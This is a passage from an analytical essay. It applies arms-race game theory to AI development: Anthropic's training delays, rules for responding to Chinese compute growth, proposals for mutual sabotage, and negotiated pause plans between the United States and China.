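These steps only loosely fit Downs and Rocke's definition of tacit bargaining. Amodei hopes to change his rivals' behavior by example, and says they copy Anthropic's safety practices once job candidates start citing them. But unlike Churchill's offer and Garwin's plan, Anthropic's steps don't depend on how rivals respond, so a rival loses nothing by ignoring them.

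OpenAI's delays are poor evidence of reciprocity. The company postponed Astra before Amodei's first essay appeared, and it delayed training because of its own security failure. The two companies may simply have been afraid of the same thing, as Bush and Gorbachev were in 1991.

### How much slowing this amounts to

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effects of such delays. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. Postponing a single training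 run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

These are projections, because nobody could yet have measured the effect of a training delay that runs until January. Parekh reports Amodei saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a rival would struggle to notice a delay of three days. Downs and Rocke's simulation suggests that even a willing partner may fail to respond to a gesture this small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

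### How Beijing and the critics read it

China's government answered the September essay within two days. A foreign ministry spokesman said that all parties should work together on AI and warned against "confrontation and vicious competition", but offered no restraint in return (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A country seeking safety might make this combined proposal, but so might one seeking to lock in its lead, so it gave Beijing little reason to trust the United States more. The two governments have since made some progress. Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents,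 which could help the two governments share some signals that would otherwise stay private.

Critics at home suspect that companies want to lock in their own lead. Trent argues that the word "frontier" here "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already at the top. He points out that Amodei published his essay days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about extinction, and he thinks the company has always sold fear of AI along with AI. The suspicion is reasonable, because mandatory testing and resident evaluators are easier to afford for a company like Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion on the stock market, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading is thin evidence, but investors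 evidently did not think the delay would be ruinous.

The waiting period would be an odd way for a leading company to protect its position. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leader and lets followers catch up. Restraint can also work when the motive is selfish, as with Green and Porter's cartel members, who restrict output purely for profit. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. The motive matters more for what outsiders should conclude, because a company protecting its position would want rules that preserve the current ranking, whether or not they make AI safer.

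Amodei believes Anthropic can best improve the industry's safety practices while it is in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that racing to stay in the lead also induces others to race.

### The three response rules applied to compute

Suppose American officials expect China to have 7.3 million H100-equivalents in a year, as in the earlier forecast, but then count 9 million. Commercial demand alone could explain the extra 1.7 million.

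Under full matching, the United States would build 1.7 million more chips than it had planned. At the H100's efficiency, they would need about 2.2 gigawatts of power, and at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $84 billion. If the Chinese chips were only running chatbots, the United States would have spent all of that money on a false alarm, and if China also matched in full, it would then build another 1.7 million chips. If each side instead matched half of the increase it saw, the United States would first add 850,000 chips, and the two sides' progressively smaller responses would total 1.7 million.

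China might not recognize the American response, because an additional 1.7 million H100-equivalents would look like ordinary growth. The United States has about 14 million, and at the worldwide growth rate its companies would already add about 23 million over the same year. China also could not match the American buildup in full, since 23 million is about three times China's whole expected stock.

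Errors in counting chips fade faster than errors in counting missiles. An unnecessary 1.7 million chips is 23 percent of a stock of 7.3 million, but 9 percent a year later if the stock grows 2.6 times. This advantage disappears if the states match each other's growth rates instead of numbers of chips, because each mistake grows along with the stock.

Companies could apply the same rules to training runs, delaying the next large run if a rival has delayed and starting it if the rival has started. But they would often learn about a run only when the model was released. If a company promised to pause and then released a model it had already finished training, a rival following tit-for-tat would mistake the release for a breach and restart its own training. Missed buildups are probably more common than such false alarms, because a secret run looks like restraint for months. Missing a buildup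 avoids retaliation, which helps two companies that both want restraint but also protects a cheater. Under a proportional response of one half, a rival that secretly gained two months would keep one month of that gain, which may be enough to decide who is ahead in this industry.

A threshold would avoid most false alarms. If the United States reacted only when China's total passed 9 million chips, commercial growth within the plausible range would never trigger a response. But if commercial demand came in at the bottom of that range, 5.6 million, China could hide a program of 3.4 million chips under the threshold, about 42 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. A rival could evade a limit on the power of any single site by spreading its chips over several sites. A limit on the computation used in one training run would allow more capable models every year as algorithms improved.

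Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, which would block a model that reaches a certain level without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Rivals could settle on a number for the cap without much discussion, but each would have to know what the other's chips were being used for. A threshold still seems the least bad of the three rules for rival states, because forecasts are so uncertain that the other two would need constant correction.

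### Sabotage as a threshold response

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a threshold response with a much harsher punishment. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage its project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The response has to come early, because punishing a rival the next year, as in tit-for-tat, is no use if its lead has already settled the contest.

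The threat of sabotage deters only if the rival expects the other state to notice in time, to be willing to attack and to succeed. In Gan's model of a pause, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance that it fails reaches 32 percent. The same threshold applies to sabotage if being sabotaged leaves the cheater no worse off than an open race would. If each of the three conditions has an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 34 percent, and the threat is just strong enough. If each has a 60 percent chance, the combined chance is 22 percent, and the threat fails.

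Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt the second and third conditions. They think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's program, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either country might take that risk if the other's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also cite other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably won't work.

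False alarms worry me more than weak deterrence. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in one year out of twenty, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Only about a third of alarms would be real, so a state that sabotaged its rival after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. It would also be relying on estimates of capability, which is what outsiders can observe least. An attack on another country's data centers is harder to reverse than a mistaken price war, which a cartel can end after ten weeks.

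### Whether both sides want joint restraint

The arms-race results assume, among other things, a stable preference for joint restraint over a joint race. President Trump replied to the calls for a slowdown that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds like deadlock. Rendall and colleagues find his government less consistent, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports. They also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Preferences can also shift quickly. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, when nobody would have known what to do with the extra time.

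*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. That case assumes that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be very dangerous, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own country's democracy. The paper therefore treats the contest as an assurance game. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0.

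With those payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race, so even poor verification would be enough. But Katzke and Futerman give another example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The two outcomes would be equally disastrous, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10 percent. The argument shows that racing is dangerous, but how much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on how great the danger is.

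*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interest favors a moratorium. In its model, each of two states either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins by racing, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. The next table applies the paper's formulas with low uncertainty about the technology. The last four columns show how bad a catastrophe has to be for each outcome, in multiples of the value of a safe win.

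| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6–8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8–4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4–3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched states face a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is below 1.6 and an assurance game when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, so they have nothing to bargain over. A state with a large lead may pause alone while its rival tries to overtake it, which is what opponents of a unilateral pause fear.

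The 15 percent risk matters a good deal, because at 5 percent the prisoner's dilemma between equals would extend to a cost of 2.9. How governments perceive the danger also matters. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but their evidence is mostly Western open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, and two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause. States in their model choose only once, so it cannot test whether reciprocity could sustain a pause.

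### A lead that ends the game

Reciprocity needs a next round. Return to the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 with a discount factor of 0.95, where lasting restraint is worth 60. Suppose a state that arms secretly for one period has a chance w of gaining a permanent lead worth 5 a period, and otherwise ends up in a race worth 1 a period. Cheating is then worth

5 + 0.95 × [100w + 20(1 − w)] = 24 + 76w,

so restraint survives as long as w is below 47 percent. If a permanent lead is worth 20 a period, the limit falls to 10 percent. Arms-race results can therefore survive a modest chance that one secret advance settles everything, but not a large chance combined with an enormous prize.

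Opinions differ on how likely such a lead is. Katzke and Futerman say it would require a sudden jump in capability that also undermined nuclear deterrence. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erode any lead. Companies that release models every few months are playing a repeated game for now. Governments may be too, but a government that thinks the last round is close has little reason to fear retaliation.

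The results also require each side to see what the other does. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need enormous data centers, though ordinary AI businesses build those too. They concede that the project would be harder to detect if developers could spread training over many sites or use far less compute. Outsiders already cannot see the waiting periods and training delays of 2026, so the embedded evaluators may be the most useful part of Amodei's plan. The evaluators could provide the kind of disclosure that Fudenberg and Koh recommend, though a foreign government would still have to trust them.

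Finally, a victim of cheating must be able to undo the cheater's gains, or at least stop them from growing. A company can delete a model it trained in breach of a promise, but its researchers will remember what they learned. Rivals can limit the damage by copying released models, hiring staff or stealing secrets. The models of arms races apply reasonably well if imitation is fast enough that cheating gives a lead of only a few months, but not if AI that improves itself advances faster than anyone can copy it.

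### Plan A, the negotiated alternative

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Parekh, he also estimates that the American lead over China is generally no more than six to twelve months. If these estimates are right, American companies cannot gain the time he wants just by giving up their lead. Either China must slow down too, or export controls must widen the gap. Asking for those controls, however, makes Chinese cooperation less likely.

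Lifland and the AI Futures Project conclude that the two governments need a deal. They believe making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown such as their Plan A, on which Gan based his model. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

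Although this proposal is a plan for a treaty, it shares features with tacit bargaining. Like Garwin's 1985 plan, it opens with a unilateral act that is large, public and reversible. It also specifies what will happen if the other side doesn't respond. Anthropic's 14-day wait is easy to reverse but has none of the other features. The proposed pause would be a far greater sacrifice, and China would need some way to verify that American laboratories had stopped. The deal that followed would also face the obstacles that held up earlier treaties, including haggling over terms and concern that inspectors would learn too much.
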